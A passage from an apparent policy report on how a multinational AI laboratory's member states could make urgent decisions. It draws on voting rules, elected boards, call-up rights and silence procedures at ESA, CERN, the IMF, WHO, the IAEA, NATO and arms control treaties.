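The threshold proved useful in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic forced ESA to cancel a committee meeting and the next was not due until June. ESA's *Measures to ensure business continuity in the European Space industry* (2020) proposed a written vote on urgent contracts, after a round of questions and answers. Policy papers had to wait for a proper meeting, and management would withdraw any contract that seemed unlikely to win a large majority. Purchases below the threshold continued as usual, since their approval process was already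 fully digital.

The same committee also authorizes transfers of technology outside the member states, a function closer to what a multinational AI laboratory would need. A separate board of member-state representatives used to do this. According to ESA, members received each application confidentially on a standard form that described the technology, its use and its destination. The board met only if a case was controversial.

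ESA's rules on intellectual property, published by ESA (2023), list what the states have to take into account:

- the agency's exclusively peaceful purposes
- the competitiveness of European industry
- the export controls of the member states
- any reciprocity that may be appropriate
- restrictions on passing the technology on to others
- existing agreements on technology transfer

These are considerations to weigh, and they can conflict. A sale that helps a European manufacturer may give a sensitive component to a government with a large missile programme. It is easier to leave such broad discretion to a committee on which every state sits than to a seven-state board, because every state can then argue its own view of the risk and vote.

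The member states' power over a technology transfer depends on who owns the technology. They must authorize any transfer of technology that ESA owns, but if a contractor owns it, they can only make a recommendation to the national authority that issues the export licence. Similarly, if an AI laboratory owned its models, its member states could reserve a veto over who receives a copy. If a private partner owned them, the states' committee might only be able to advise that company's home government.

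### Programmes in which only some states take part

Most of ESA's committees deal with activities that concern every member. Its programme boards mainly follow particular fields, such as launchers, Earth observation, satellite navigation and human spaceflight, and many programmes in these fields are optional. Once the council has accepted an optional programme, each state has three months to opt out. The others agree on the programme's phases, its costs and how to share those costs.

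From then on, a state outside the programme has no vote on questions that relate only to that programme, either in the council or in a subordinate body, unless all the participants agree otherwise. This rule comes from the treaty and the council's rules of procedure, as published by ESA. A country that is not a member of ESA can receive a vote on a programme it has joined.

This reduces the number of votes needed. ESA has had 23 members since Slovenia joined in 2025, according to ESA (2025), so a decision by two-thirds of all members takes 16 votes. A programme with nine participating states needs only six votes to start its next phase, provided those six states pay at least two-thirds of the contributions. Two participants that together pay 35 per cent can still block it. But a failed vote doesn't necessarily end the programme, because the states that want to continue may agree an arrangement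 among themselves. If costs rise more than 20 per cent above the agreed budget, any participant may withdraw.

The system is fair as long as non-participating states have little at stake. Italy can fairly decide on a launcher without Estonia if Estonia neither pays for it nor suffers when it fails. Participants decide alone only on questions that "exclusively" concern their programme, and questions that also affect other members go back to all of them. The full council also decides on any transfer of ownership of the satellites and equipment.

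Few of the urgent decisions at an AI laboratory would pass this test. If nine of its twenty members paid for a model that could attack power grids, the other eleven members' grids would also be at risk. Voting by participants only might suit a medical application or a shared computing centre, where those who pay also bear most of the consequences, but the paying members are too narrow a group to decide whether to continue training a dangerous model.

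### Specialized, not small

Apart from the optional programmes, none of these arrangements reduces the number of governments that have to be ready to vote. CERN has 23 member states, so its Finance Committee can have up to 46 national representatives and as many advisers. The Director-General, directors, department heads, up to five Staff Association representatives and delegates from associate member states may also attend its normal meetings. A committee of that size can read tenders thoroughly but is hardly easier to assemble than the Council.

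Committees on which every member state sits do not necessarily meet more often than the council. ESA's *Calendar of Meetings in 2019* (2019) lists five meetings of the Industrial Policy Committee and three of the Science Programme Committee, both fewer than the council's. An official who deals with space contracts all year needs less time to form a view on one than a delegate who sees it among thirty other items, but she still has to wait for the meeting and perhaps for instructions from her ministry.

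Governments mostly gain expertise and a lighter council agenda from these bodies. CERN and ESA saved more time by changing what needs approval, either by raising a threshold or by approving a plan before the bids arrive. A committee of the whole could act faster if it met by video at a few hours' notice, and CERN's chair can already hold a remote-only meeting after consulting the President of the Council. But a quorum would still require at least half the member states to join the call, each represented by someone authorized to vote.

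## Small elected boards that act for all members

An elected board can bind states that have no seat on it, and the governments that founded the International Refugee Organization in 1946 openly accepted this. The organization was to help people displaced by the Second World War return home or settle elsewhere, and in an emergency nine member states could make policy for the whole membership.

### The refugee organization's nine-state committee

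The constitution of the International Refugee Organization (1946) gave every member one vote in a General Council, which had the final say. The Council elected nine members to an Executive Committee for two years at a time and could re-elect them. Under Article 7, an urgent decision went through four steps:

1. Between council sessions, the committee could make "policy decisions of an emergency nature". A simple majority of those voting was enough, so five votes always sufficed.
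2. The committee passed its decision on to the Director-General, who had to be guided by it.
3. The Director-General reported back to the committee on what he had done.
4. The General Council could reconsider the decision.

The committee met within seven days of a written request to the Director-General. A special session of the full Council required a request from a third of the members, and the Director-General then had thirty days to convene it. The committee could also call the Council whenever it thought this necessary.

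The committee had firm control over management. It could visit refugee camps and instruct the Director-General based on what it found. In exceptional circumstances, it could dismiss him by a two-thirds vote, which the Council later had to confirm.

The treaty itself granted the emergency power and let the Council reconsider how it was used, so nobody had to argue about whether the Council could delegate that power. But Article 7 did not define an emergency, and the committee's decisions had no expiry date. The Council had to hold only two regular sessions a year for the first three years and one a year after that, so a decision could stand for months. Reconsideration might also come too late. If the committee had sent a camp's residents overseas, the Council could have changed the policy but could hardly have brought everyone back.

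The organization stopped operating in 1952, so Article 7 is better evidence of what governments were willing to sign than of how well such a power works.

### The IMF, WHO and IAEA boards

Three much larger organizations now rely on elected boards. The boards are of roughly similar size but differ in almost everything else.

| | IMF Executive Board | WHO Executive Board | IAEA Board of Governors |
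|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 25 directors | 34 | 35 |
| Selection | states elect directors, alone or in groups, every two years | the assembly elects states for three years, at least three from each region | the outgoing board designates 13 states for one year, and the conference elects 22 for two years |
| Meetings | usually several a week | at least two a year | usually five a year |
| Votes | weighted, mainly by financial contribution | one each | one each |
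| Main source of its powers | delegation by the Board of Governors | the constitution and delegation by the assembly | the statute |
| Accountability to the full membership | annual report to the Board of Governors | the assembly reviews and approves its activities | annual report to the conference, which can also request reports on any matter |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that are struggling to pay what they owe abroad. Its Executive Board, chaired by the Managing Director, conducts the Fund's daily business and approves loans. According to the IMF, the board works largely from papers that management and staff prepare. A country's voting power depends mostly on its quota, which is its financial contribution to the Fund, but every country also has the same number of basic votes. Most daily decisions need a simple majority of votes. Some major ones need 85 per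 cent, so the United States, with about 16.5 per cent, can block them alone.

Under the *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946), the World Health Assembly, in which every member state sits, elects 34 states to an executive board. Each of these states should appoint someone technically qualified in health. The board prepares the assembly's agenda, carries out its policies and nominates the Director-General, whom the assembly then appoints.

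Article 28(i) of the constitution lets the board take emergency measures when events require immediate action. It may authorize the Director-General to fight an epidemic, take part in disaster relief, or start urgent research. These measures must stay "within the functions and financial resources of the Organization", so the board can redirect money but cannot demand more from governments. This power is narrower than the refugee committee's because it covers only measures under existing policy. It is also less likely to cause disputes, because the states have already agreed on the tasks and the budget.

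WHO's board shares emergency powers with management. Villarreal (2022) points out that the Director-General gains several decision-making powers during an international health emergency, and calls such powers a major concern for WHO's relationship with its member states. The board has only two regular meetings a year, so it can hardly supervise those powers from week to week.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the civilian use of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons. According to the IAEA's *Board of Governors*, the board approves the agreements under which inspectors work and approves the publication of safety standards. It also appoints the Director General, with the approval of the General Conference, where all members sit.

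The IAEA statute gives the board the authority to carry out the agency's functions, so the board does not need a grant of authority from the conference. The conference decides certain matters, such as the budget and the admission of members. On other matters it can make proposals and ask for reports, but it can decide only those that the board refers to it. In Sarooshi's terms this is closer to a transfer than a delegation, because the conference cannot take the power back without amending the statute.

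*Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development* (Fyhr 2024) argues that the board matters more in practice than the legal texts suggest. Two-thirds of its members make a quorum, and most decisions need only a simple majority of those voting. If only the required 24 members attend, 13 can decide for an agency of about 180 member states.

### Resident or visiting members

IMF directors work full-time at the Fund's headquarters in Washington, where the Articles of Agreement require the board to function in continuous session. They can read a proposal, question the staff and vote on the same day. A health official on WHO's board has a job at home and may know better what her ministry can do, but the board's meetings have to be scheduled in advance and require travel.

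The IAEA's board falls between resident and non-resident boards. It has only five regular rounds of meetings a year, but many governors are ambassadors who already live in Vienna and can attend extra meetings without travelling. This provides most of the benefit of a resident board at little extra expense, provided the organization has its seat in a city where governments already keep missions.

A resident board also needs enough work. The IMF's board discusses loans and economic reviews every week, but a laboratory with one urgent political decision every few months would not keep seven senior officials busy. They might start to manage the laboratory themselves, or their governments might replace them with junior staff who lack the authority to make urgent decisions. Resident members could have other duties, such as following safety tests and briefing their capitals, which would also help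 them decide faster.

Video calls have made it less important for board members to live where the board meets, but members who live elsewhere may not be able to read secret documents at home. For an AI laboratory, this restriction could matter more than travel time, because a member who may see the results of a dangerous-capability test only in a secure room needs to live near one.

### Guaranteed seats for the largest contributors

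Ten of the IAEA's thirteen designated seats go to the members most advanced in nuclear technology. The other three go to the most advanced member in each region that the ten do not cover. The outgoing board selects these members each year, so the states that already have the seats help decide who keeps them.

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) shows from the agency's archives that governments quarrelled over this idea before the agency existed. Belgium, then a major producer of uranium, argued in 1956 that producers had a right to seats because there would be no agency without them. Burma feared a monopoly by a few countries. India warned of "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" known before. Egypt suggested that states claiming technical superiority should have to prove it.

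Belgium had a point, because an organization that depends on a few states for its material, money or technology can't do much if those states ignore its decisions, and they may refuse to join a body whose board could exclude them. But a claim to a seat based on technology goes out of date, and states disagree about how to measure it. In 1988 an IAEA working group tried six ways of dividing the board's seats among regions, including by population, nuclear power, research capability and financial contribution. It concluded that looking for a single decisive factor was futile. An expert group later found a fair amount of agreement on criteria for the designated seats but none on how to weight those criteria.

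The IMF has no permanent seats on its board. Until 2016 its five largest contributors appointed their own directors. Members now elect all the directors, and a country with enough votes can elect one by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, in an edition that predates the board's latest enlargement, names six countries with their own representatives: the United States, China, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. A rising country can in principle win such a seat without a treaty amendment, since governments must review the quotas at least every five years. But changing the quotas requires 85 per cent of the votes, and in practice the states that would lose votes have to agree.

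Large contributors also have influence beyond their formal seats. By convention, European countries choose the IMF's Managing Director and the US Treasury nominates the first deputy. When Gita Gopinath left the deputy's post in August 2025, the US Treasury Secretary's chief of staff was to replace her, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Gita Gopinath’s departure rekindles debate about US exorbitant influence at IMF* (2025). The Bretton Woods Project, a long-standing critic of the IMF, also objects to the US veto.

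WHO's constitution guarantees no state a seat on the board, but the assembly can re-elect a state any number of times, so a large contributor can return regularly if enough other states want it there. An AI laboratory would probably find it hard to persuade the state that hosts its computing centre to accept the risk of not being elected. The host could cut the centre's power, so a board decision made without it might have little effect.

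### Rotation

States without a guaranteed seat usually have to take turns. At the IAEA, the conference fills eleven of the 22 elected seats each year, and a state that has finished its two-year term cannot be re-elected immediately. Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), a Chinese news item on the election of 17 September 2026, lists the latest eleven: Angola, Brazil, Greece, Honduras, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Slovakia and Sweden. Regional groups generally agree whose turn it is before the conference votes.

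Rotation spreads experience of the board's work and gives its members a reason to consider the states outside it, since they will soon be outside again themselves. But if the IAEA's roughly 167 other members shared the elected seats equally, each would serve for only two years in about fifteen. The board also loses a good part of its experience every September, even during a crisis.

The wait would be shorter in a small organization but still long compared with the pace of AI development. Suppose a laboratory has twenty member states and a board of seven, with three permanent seats and two-year terms for the other four. Each of the remaining seventeen states would serve about once every eight and a half years. A government that has just left the board would have no vote on several generations of models.

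Longer terms or re-election would keep more experience on the board, but other states would wait even longer for a seat. WHO's three-year terms are a reasonable compromise. They are staggered, so each region elects at least one state every year and most members stay on after each election.

### Constituencies

The IMF groups countries into constituencies that share a director, so every member is always represented on its board. A country may still wait a long time for one of its own nationals to hold the post.

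These groups can be very large. Until 2024, the 45 countries of Sub-Saharan Africa had two directors between them. In July of that year the Fund's governors voted to add a 25th director, and the region reorganized itself into three constituencies, according to Business Today NG's *IMF expands executive board to 25*. Each director now represents an average of about 15 countries and can give each more time.

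The extra director brought no extra votes. MyJoyOnline reported that Africa's 54 countries had 6.5 per cent of the voting rights, and that Sub-Saharan Africa had about half of that. Its three directors therefore hold 12 per cent of the seats and a little over 3 per cent of the votes. An extra director may still be useful on a board that usually seeks agreement before it votes, since a director with few votes can raise a problem that nobody else has noticed, but would help much less in a close vote.

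A director shared by several countries can't easily represent them when they disagree, and combining the votes within a constituency is a separate problem. At the IAEA, each governor speaks only for their own state. Regional groups help choose the board's members, but a country whose neighbour holds one of its group's seats may still learn little about what that neighbour said in the meeting.

### Instructions from capitals

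As at CERN, board members who act on instructions can commit their governments but may have to consult them first. WHO's constitution calls for board members with technical knowledge of health, and since 1998 the assembly's position has been that they also serve as government representatives.

Critics say politics tends to dominate these boards. Rauf (2024), in *Is the IAEA Board up to the job*, complains of politicization, factions and a lack of technical focus on a board that has to deal with Iran, North Korea and attacks on nuclear facilities. WHO's board has similar trouble. Health Policy Watch reported that at the board's 158th session, a dispute over rights to technology delayed a global plan against drug-resistant infections, and the board approved a compromise by Nepal and Ethiopia to reopen negotiations.

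Independent experts would probably not have done better in these cases. Whether a company must share its technology with poorer countries is a political question, and if experts had settled it among themselves, governments would probably have reopened it in the assembly. Technical members are more useful where the states have already decided the policy and the board only has to judge whether the facts meet their conditions.

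A director who represents a constituency of fifteen governments cannot follow all their instructions when they conflict, so the director has more freedom to use their own judgment and can respond faster. However, each of those governments can say, with some justification, that it did not approve the result.

### States without a seat

African states had particular reason to distrust the IAEA's elections. The first board had 23 members, and Africa and the Middle East were sure of only one elected seat between them. Some governments believed that a gentlemen's agreement entitled the region to a second, but in 1957 the conference did not elect Morocco, the region's other candidate.

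In 1961 the conference approved an amendment that would give the region three elected seats, but at the same session it failed to elect an African country to the board. India called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". The United Kingdom then proposed that two African states take part in the board's work with every right except a vote. Ghana and Tunisia accepted and joined the meetings in 1962, although some governments spoke of second-class membership. The amendment came into force the following February.

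For Ghana and Tunisia, observer status was a stopgap while they waited for the amendment. Observer status is more useful where states mainly lack information. An observer hears the arguments, can warn the board about consequences it has missed, and can tell its own government what to expect. The IAEA could introduce observer status without changing the statute. Similarly, after eleven years of talks about the board's composition, the only concrete result of the 1988 working group was the opening of two board committees to non-members.

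A larger board would give more states a vote, but the members have to agree on who gets the new seats. In the 1980s Spain and Italy each proposed an IAEA board of 44 members. The United States replied, probably correctly, that consensus would become harder, costs would rise and meetings would be more difficult to schedule. Italy and its allies thought, probably also correctly, that a larger board would be more transparent and would bring in capable states that wanted more responsibility.

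In 1999 the IAEA's conference finally approved a board of 43. The change is still not in force because two-thirds of all members must ratify it, and only 68 had done so by 2025. As the agency's membership grew, the number required rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 by 2025. The conference must also confirm, by 90 per cent of the votes, a list that assigns every member to a region. Arab states did not want Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group before there was peace there, and there is no official list.

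WHO needed about seven years to add its last two seats, also by treaty amendment. The IMF's treaty sets a standard board size of twenty but lets the governors change it by an 85 per cent vote, so the IMF added its 25th director about a year after announcing the plan. The World Tourism Organization can add seats without an amendment because its statutes (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1977) provide one council seat for every five full members. This keeps each state's chances of a seat steady as the membership grows, but the board becomes larger and harder to assemble.

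Rotation does not help a state that cannot stand for election. A state must belong to a regional group to be eligible for the IAEA's board, but no group has to accept it. Kazakhstan tried to join one for more than thirty years. In 2025 it threatened to contest a seat that the Philippines expected to receive, and after hurried negotiations it joined the Far East group. Twelve members still belonged to no group in September 2026, according to Mayhew.

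Observers can speak but not vote, and a state that joins the board by rotation can vote only on later decisions. To change an earlier decision, states without a seat need a way to bring it before the full council. A third of the refugee organization's members could force a special session, whereas WHO requires a request from the board or a majority of members. At the IAEA, even a special session of the conference might only be able to ask the board for a report.

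## Whether a small board decides as the full council would

The more often a board would decide differently from the full council, the more states without a seat on the board need a way to reach the council. Suppose, for example, that an organization has a board of seven and 21 member states with one vote each. Its council needs two-thirds of all members, or 14 votes, to adopt a proposal.

### Three states behind each director

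In one version of this board, the states form seven constituencies of three, each with a director who asks all three governments and follows the majority. A director's vote in favour therefore means that at least two of the three agree. Four directors are a majority of the board, so it can approve a proposal that only eight of the 21 states support.

| Votes the board needs | Fewest states in favour when the board approves | Most states in favour when the board refuses |
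|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 13 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 12 | 17 |
| 7 | 14 | 19 |

Only a unanimous board guarantees that at least 14 states are in favour. However, if the board needs all seven votes, two states in one constituency can block a proposal that the other 19 support. A board that needs four votes never refuses a proposal the council would adopt, because 14 supporters always secure at least four directors' votes. But it can approve a proposal that 13 states oppose.

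The guarantee also depends on directors voting as their constituencies want. If each director consults only her own government, even a unanimous vote may reflect the views of just seven states.

### When contributions count as well

Suppose the council also requires a double majority, so the states in favour must pay at least two-thirds of the budget. Three large states pay 20 per cent each, and the other eighteen share the remaining 40 per cent equally. Each large state shares a director with two small ones.

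Even a unanimous board no longer guarantees a majority in the council if each director's vote counts for the contributions of the whole constituency. The board appears to have 100 per cent of the budget behind it, but only two small states in each constituency may be in favour, and those 14 states pay 31 per cent of the budget.

Weighting the votes inside each constituency by contribution does not solve this. Each large state would then always outvote its two partners, so six small states could never change their director's vote. The three large states would also control 73 per cent of the contributions on the board while paying only 60 per cent. Counting each state that agrees, along with its own contribution, would be more accurate than using the directors' totals.

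### Voting power in the IMF's constituencies

The IMF has similar problems, because the number of votes each director casts depends mostly on financial contributions. Researchers distinguish a member's number of votes from its voting power, which is how often its vote can change the result. *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach* (Leech, 2003) gives an example from the European Economic Community, which had six members between 1958 and 1972. Some decisions needed 12 votes. Luxembourg had one vote and the others had two or four each, so any combination of the others' votes added up to an even number. The total could never be exactly 11, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the result.

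Leech and Leech, in *Voting Power in the Bretton Woods Institutions*, used data from 2003 to examine countries' voting power within their IMF constituencies. Assuming that each constituency decides by a majority of its members' weighted votes, they found that 41 countries, or 22 per cent of the membership, had no voting power. Most of these countries shared a constituency with Italy, Canada, Switzerland, Brazil or India, each of which held more than half of its constituency's votes.

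No country in the constituency led by Spain held a majority of its votes, but five of the eight members were still powerless. Spain had 30,739 votes, Venezuela 26,841 and Mexico 26,108, and a majority required 46,495. Any two of these three could form a majority. Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua had 9,301 votes between them, so even with Spain they reached only 40,040.

Leech and Leech calculate a country's power on the board by multiplying its power within its constituency by the constituency's power on the board. Belgium could change the result in 7.6 per cent of possible votes among the governors but in 13.6 per cent on the board, because its director also cast its constituency partners' votes. The figure for the United Kingdom, which had no partners, fell from 17.9 per cent among the governors to 14.1 per cent on the board.

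The same method shows why voting power is a poor measure of whether a board agrees with its council. In the 21-state example, a state decides its director's vote in half of all possible cases. If the board needs four votes, that director decides the result in 20 of 64 cases, so the state is decisive about 16 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent in the council. Every state has more voting power through the board, even though the board can approve what the council would reject.

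*Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) measures voting power in the IMF as it stood in March 2025. Seven of the 25 directors on the board could pass an ordinary decision, whereas it took at least nine countries to pass one among the governors. The paper's index counts only the smallest possible winning coalitions. By this measure, 77 of 188 countries had some power among the governors, but only 38 had any on the board.

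Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues rank Guatemala among the ten most powerful countries on the board, although it was powerless in the 2003 figures. Both its constituency and the method have changed since then. The researchers ask which members of a constituency the other directors would need to complete a majority on the board, and they do not assume a vote within the constituency. A country's score therefore depends a good deal on how the researcher thinks constituencies work.

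The IMF does not require constituencies to vote. Leech and Leech (2009), in *Reforming IMF and World Bank governance*, point out that a director may record members' different views but must cast all their votes together. Critics also object that many power indices treat every combination of votes as equally likely. Leech replies that such indices describe the rules, not how governments behave, and that cases like Luxembourg's follow from simple arithmetic. He is right about the arithmetic, but a country without voting power may still persuade its director. Woods and Lombardi (2005), in *Effective representation and the role of coalitions within the IMF*, therefore also examine influences other than votes, such as informal coalitions between constituencies.

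### A board drawn by lot

Suppose instead that there are no constituencies and the organization fills the board by drawing seven of the 21 states by lot. Each of the seven votes only for itself, and 12 of the 21 states favour a proposal. The council would reject the proposal, which is two votes short. The board's decision depends on how many of the 12 have a seat.

The number of supporters on such a board follows what statisticians call a hypergeometric distribution, as *Representative Committees of Peers* (2020) notes for random committees in general. There are 116,280 ways to choose seven states from 21. To count the boards with four supporters, multiply the ways to choose four of the 12 supporters by the ways to choose three of the nine opponents:

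- four supporters and three opponents: 495 × 84 = 41,580 boards
- five supporters and two opponents: 792 × 36 = 28,512 boards
- six supporters and one opponent: 924 × 9 = 8,316 boards
- seven supporters: 792 × 1 = 792 boards

If four votes are enough, 79,200 of the 116,280 possible boards, or 68 per cent, approve the proposal. The table also shows the opposite error, in which 14 states are in favour and the board rejects a proposal the council would adopt.

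| Votes the board needs | Board approves although only 12 states are in favour | Board refuses although 14 states are in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 13% |
| 5 | 32% | 43% |
| 6 | 8% | 79% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 97% |

No voting rule makes both errors rare. Requiring five votes out of seven comes closest to the council's two-thirds, but the board would still often get close cases wrong. It is much more reliable when support is well above or below two-thirds. If 18 states are in favour, the board has a 97 per cent chance of approving, and if only six are, the chance is 0.6 per cent. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025), a study of citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, similarly finds that the number of members needed depends on the decision and on how people's preferences are structured.

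These percentages are only a benchmark, because real boards are not random samples. Reserved seats and regional shares may put states with similar interests on the board together. The board is certain to approve the proposal if all seven members come from the 12 supporters, and certain to refuse it if they all come from the nine opponents.

Deliberate selection can also work better than a lottery. A board with the same proportions as the council's 12 supporters and nine opponents would have four supporters and three opponents, so under a five-vote rule it would refuse the proposal, as the council would. But whoever allocates the seats has to know which division will matter. A board balanced by region may still heavily over- or under-represent the states that build advanced AI.

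### Written consent from fourteen states

One way to prevent wrong approvals is to require the directors who vote in favour to have documented consent from states that hold a council majority. In the version with constituencies, this means 14 states. Five directors, who represent 15 states, are enough if all those states consent, but four are never enough. A director whose states disagree can count only those that have consented, which the IMF's rule against splitting votes would not allow.

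This saves the time it takes to convene the council, but governments still need time to decide, and the board must wait for the fourteenth consent. If one government replies every six hours and all of them agree, the board has its majority after three and a half days. Each refusal adds another six hours.

Governments can save more time by consenting in advance, but advance consent, like conditions set by the council, covers only what they foresaw. Each consent should name the exact text it covers, or a director could use it for a proposal that has since changed. The treaty or the council's rules must also recognize approval given this way.

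### Calling a decision up to the council

The alternative is to let the board decide but give any three states the right to refer the decision to the full council within a set time. Three should usually be easy to find, because at least eight states do not support any proposal the council would reject.

Call-up works best when the board is divided. Just over half of the 79,200 boards that wrongly approve the proposal do so by four votes to three, and the three losing members can call up the decision themselves. If the vote is five to two, the two losing members need one of the seven opponents without a seat to join them. If the board is unanimous, three of the nine opponents outside it have to act.

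Suppose each opponent without a seat has a one-in-five chance of learning about the decision and reacting in time, independently of the others. The probability of a call-up is 79 per cent after a five-to-two vote but only 26 per cent after a unanimous one. States without a seat are therefore least protected when the board is unanimous.

The European Union has a very fast call-up procedure for failing banks. The executive session of its Single Resolution Board (SRB) has six full-time members, who must not take instructions from any government. They also sit in the plenary session with representatives of 21 national authorities, according to the SRB's *Plenary members*. Under EU law, a rescue scheme that needs more than €5 billion from the board's common fund goes to the plenary, and it stands unless a plenary member calls a meeting within three hours. If one does, the plenary decides by a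 majority of its members, and that majority must represent at least 30 per cent of the contributions to the fund.

Three hours may be enough because the plenary members are specialists whose authorities must by law act independently, so they should not need instructions from a minister. The authorities of the countries where the bank operates also take part in the executive session's decision, so the countries most affected should already know the case when the three hours begin. Board members of an AI laboratory who had to consult their governments would probably need longer.

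Other organizations allow much more time. Under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, which gave carbon credits to projects in developing countries, a project's registration became final after eight weeks unless someone requested a review. According to the UNFCCC, a country involved in the project or at least three board members could request one. The campaign group CDM Watch complained that countries hardly ever used this right. They may have been satisfied with the projects or may not have looked closely, so a lack of requests is weak evidence that states agree with a board.

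The waiting period delays every decision, even if nobody objects. If three states object, the council may need another one to three weeks to review the decision. Suspending it until then lets three states delay something the other 18 support, but if it takes effect immediately, the council may act too late. An AI laboratory could apply an order to pause training immediately but let no model leave its premises until the call-up period had ended.

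Call-up also protects only states that hear about the decision in time and are allowed to read the papers. A three-hour window that opens at two in the morning is of little use to a government without a duty officer. A state whose officials are not allowed to see the results of a dangerous-capability test cannot judge whether the board was right. It can either trust the members who have read the results or call up every decision as a precaution, which would make the board pointless.

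## Deadlines, silence and what happens when nobody decides

The default outcome is what happens if a body takes no decision by its deadline. For example, a board decision that stands unless three states call it up passes if nobody acts, but under other rules a proposal fails. In an urgent case, the default can matter as much as the required majority, because some governments will probably not answer in time. It matters most when members decide without a meeting. In a meeting, the chair can ask a quiet delegate for her view, but when a proposal goes out by e-mail, the chair cannot easily tell whether anyone in the delegate's ministry has read it.

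### Written votes

In a written vote, members reply by a deadline and the organization counts the replies. CERN's Finance Committee can award urgent contracts this way, which may save up to 12 weeks of waiting for its next meeting. Article 11.3 of the Procurement Rules, in the version published by CERN (2017), has four steps:

1. Management informs the committee's chair, who decides whether the contract is urgent.
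2. If the chair agrees that it is, CERN e-mails the proposal to all the member states' delegations.
3. Delegations have three working days to approve, disapprove or abstain.
4. Only delegations that reply in time count as present and voting. The contract needs the same quorum and majority as at a meeting.

As at a meeting, twelve of CERN's 23 member states make a quorum, so a contract can pass with seven votes for and five against. But if one of the five opponents does not reply, there are only eleven replies and the contract fails for lack of a quorum. An opponent can therefore sometimes block a contract by not replying when a no vote would let it pass. An abstention helps the proposal in such a case, because it counts towards the quorum but not towards the majority.

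The committee's 2022 terms of reference still cite Article 11.3. *Streamlined procurement now helps us all* (Hartley) reports that the Council changed the Procurement Rules in June 2024, and CERN's *FAP official documents* lists the current Financial Rules as restricted. *Proposed changes to the Procurement Rules*, which Lara (2024) presented to delegates, proposed a new structure for the rules but did not mention the urgent procedure. The three working days have therefore probably survived, perhaps under a different article number.

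The IMF's governors can also vote without meeting. They cancelled their regular meeting in 2021 because of the pandemic, and the IMF's *Official Business of the Fund* put the year's business to them in writing. Under the Fund's by-laws, a written motion fails unless a majority of the governors reply and together hold two-thirds of the total votes. The 2021 resolution was to take effect on the last day allowed for voting, so governors could not speed it up by replying early. An organization that needs faster decisions would do better to let them take effect as soon as enough votes arrive.

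### Approval unless someone objects

Under a no-objection procedure, a proposal passes unless enough members object by the deadline. The IMF's Executive Board uses a version called approval by lapse of time, in which a single director can force a meeting.

The IMF's *Rules for the 2022 Regular Election of Executive Directors* (2022) went to directors on Wednesday 22 June. The board's approval was automatic unless someone asked for a meeting by noon the following Tuesday. The IMF's *Board Meeting Operations Under the New Ways of Working* (2022) went out on a Friday in July, with a deadline of 5.30 p.m. the next Wednesday. A committee of directors had already commented on this second paper and endorsed the revised text, so most of the argument was over before it went out.

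The Fund has stricter rules for its regular reviews of members' economies, known as Article IV consultations. Under the IMF's *Lapse of Time Procedures for Article IV Consultations*, which the board last amended in 2012, the board can complete a review without discussion only if the country faces no acute risks, its policies are unlikely to affect other countries much, and nobody expects it to borrow from the Fund. The director who represents the country must also agree. The board cannot use the procedure for the same country twice in a row.

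Any director may object, without stating a reason, until two business days before the period ends. The memorandum that starts the procedure already reserves a date for a board discussion, so a director who objects knows that this will lead to a meeting rather than an indefinite delay.

NATO, the North American and European military alliance, has no fixed period for its silence procedure. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies (2003), a US defence research institute, NATO uses the procedure when some ambassadors cannot yet give their governments' positions at a meeting. The Secretary General or a committee chair circulates a draft and sets a deadline, and the draft passes unless a member objects in writing by then. If a member objects, the draft normally goes back to the same body for more negotiation.

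The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a much slower procedure for technical changes, such as a new location for a monitoring station. Once its 51-member Executive Council recommends a change, all member states have 90 days to object, and a single objection sends the question to the full conference. The same applies if the Council recommends rejecting a change, so a state that wants the change can also force the conference to decide.

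| Procedure | Time limit | What stops approval | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, urgent contract | three working days | too few replies, or no majority in favour | no award by e-mail |
| IMF board, the two papers from 2022 | five or six days, including a weekend | one request for a meeting | the board meets |
| IMF board, economic review | objections until two business days before the end | one objection | discussion on the reserved date |
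| NATO silence procedure | set case by case | one written objection | normally more negotiation |
| EU bank rescue above €5 billion | three hours | one call for a meeting | the plenary votes |
| Test ban treaty, technical change | 90 days | one objection | the conference decides |

All the no-objection procedures in the table let one member stop approval, so they save time only if every member accepts the proposal. They differ in what happens after an objection. At the IMF, an objection leads to a discussion and perhaps a vote, which the objector may lose. At NATO, where members make all decisions by consensus (NATO, 2023), the objector can keep blocking the proposal.

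France, Germany and Belgium broke a NATO silence procedure in February 2003 by sending letters of objection before the deadline. The Secretary General had started the procedure after the United States asked NATO to plan the defence of Turkey in case Iraq attacked it during the coming war. The three governments thought that agreeing would help to justify that war. Their objections meant that, by default, no planning would begin, and the states that could not accept this turned to another body. Gallis (2003) recounts in *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* that the United States had the request moved to the Defence Planning Committee, on which France had no seat. Germany dropped its objection, Belgium did not want to stand alone, and the committee approved the planning. NATO sent surveillance aircraft and Patriot missiles.

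### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests

Two arms control treaties let a member state demand an inspection on another member's territory if it suspects a serious violation. Both give an executive council a short time to vote, but they have opposite defaults for this nearly identical decision.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all the members of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Members may vote to stop it only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the state that requested the inspection nor the state it accuses may take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them don't.

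Under the test ban treaty, an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour from the 51-member Executive Council within 96 hours of the request. Otherwise, preparations stop. The requesting state and the accused state may speak but not vote.

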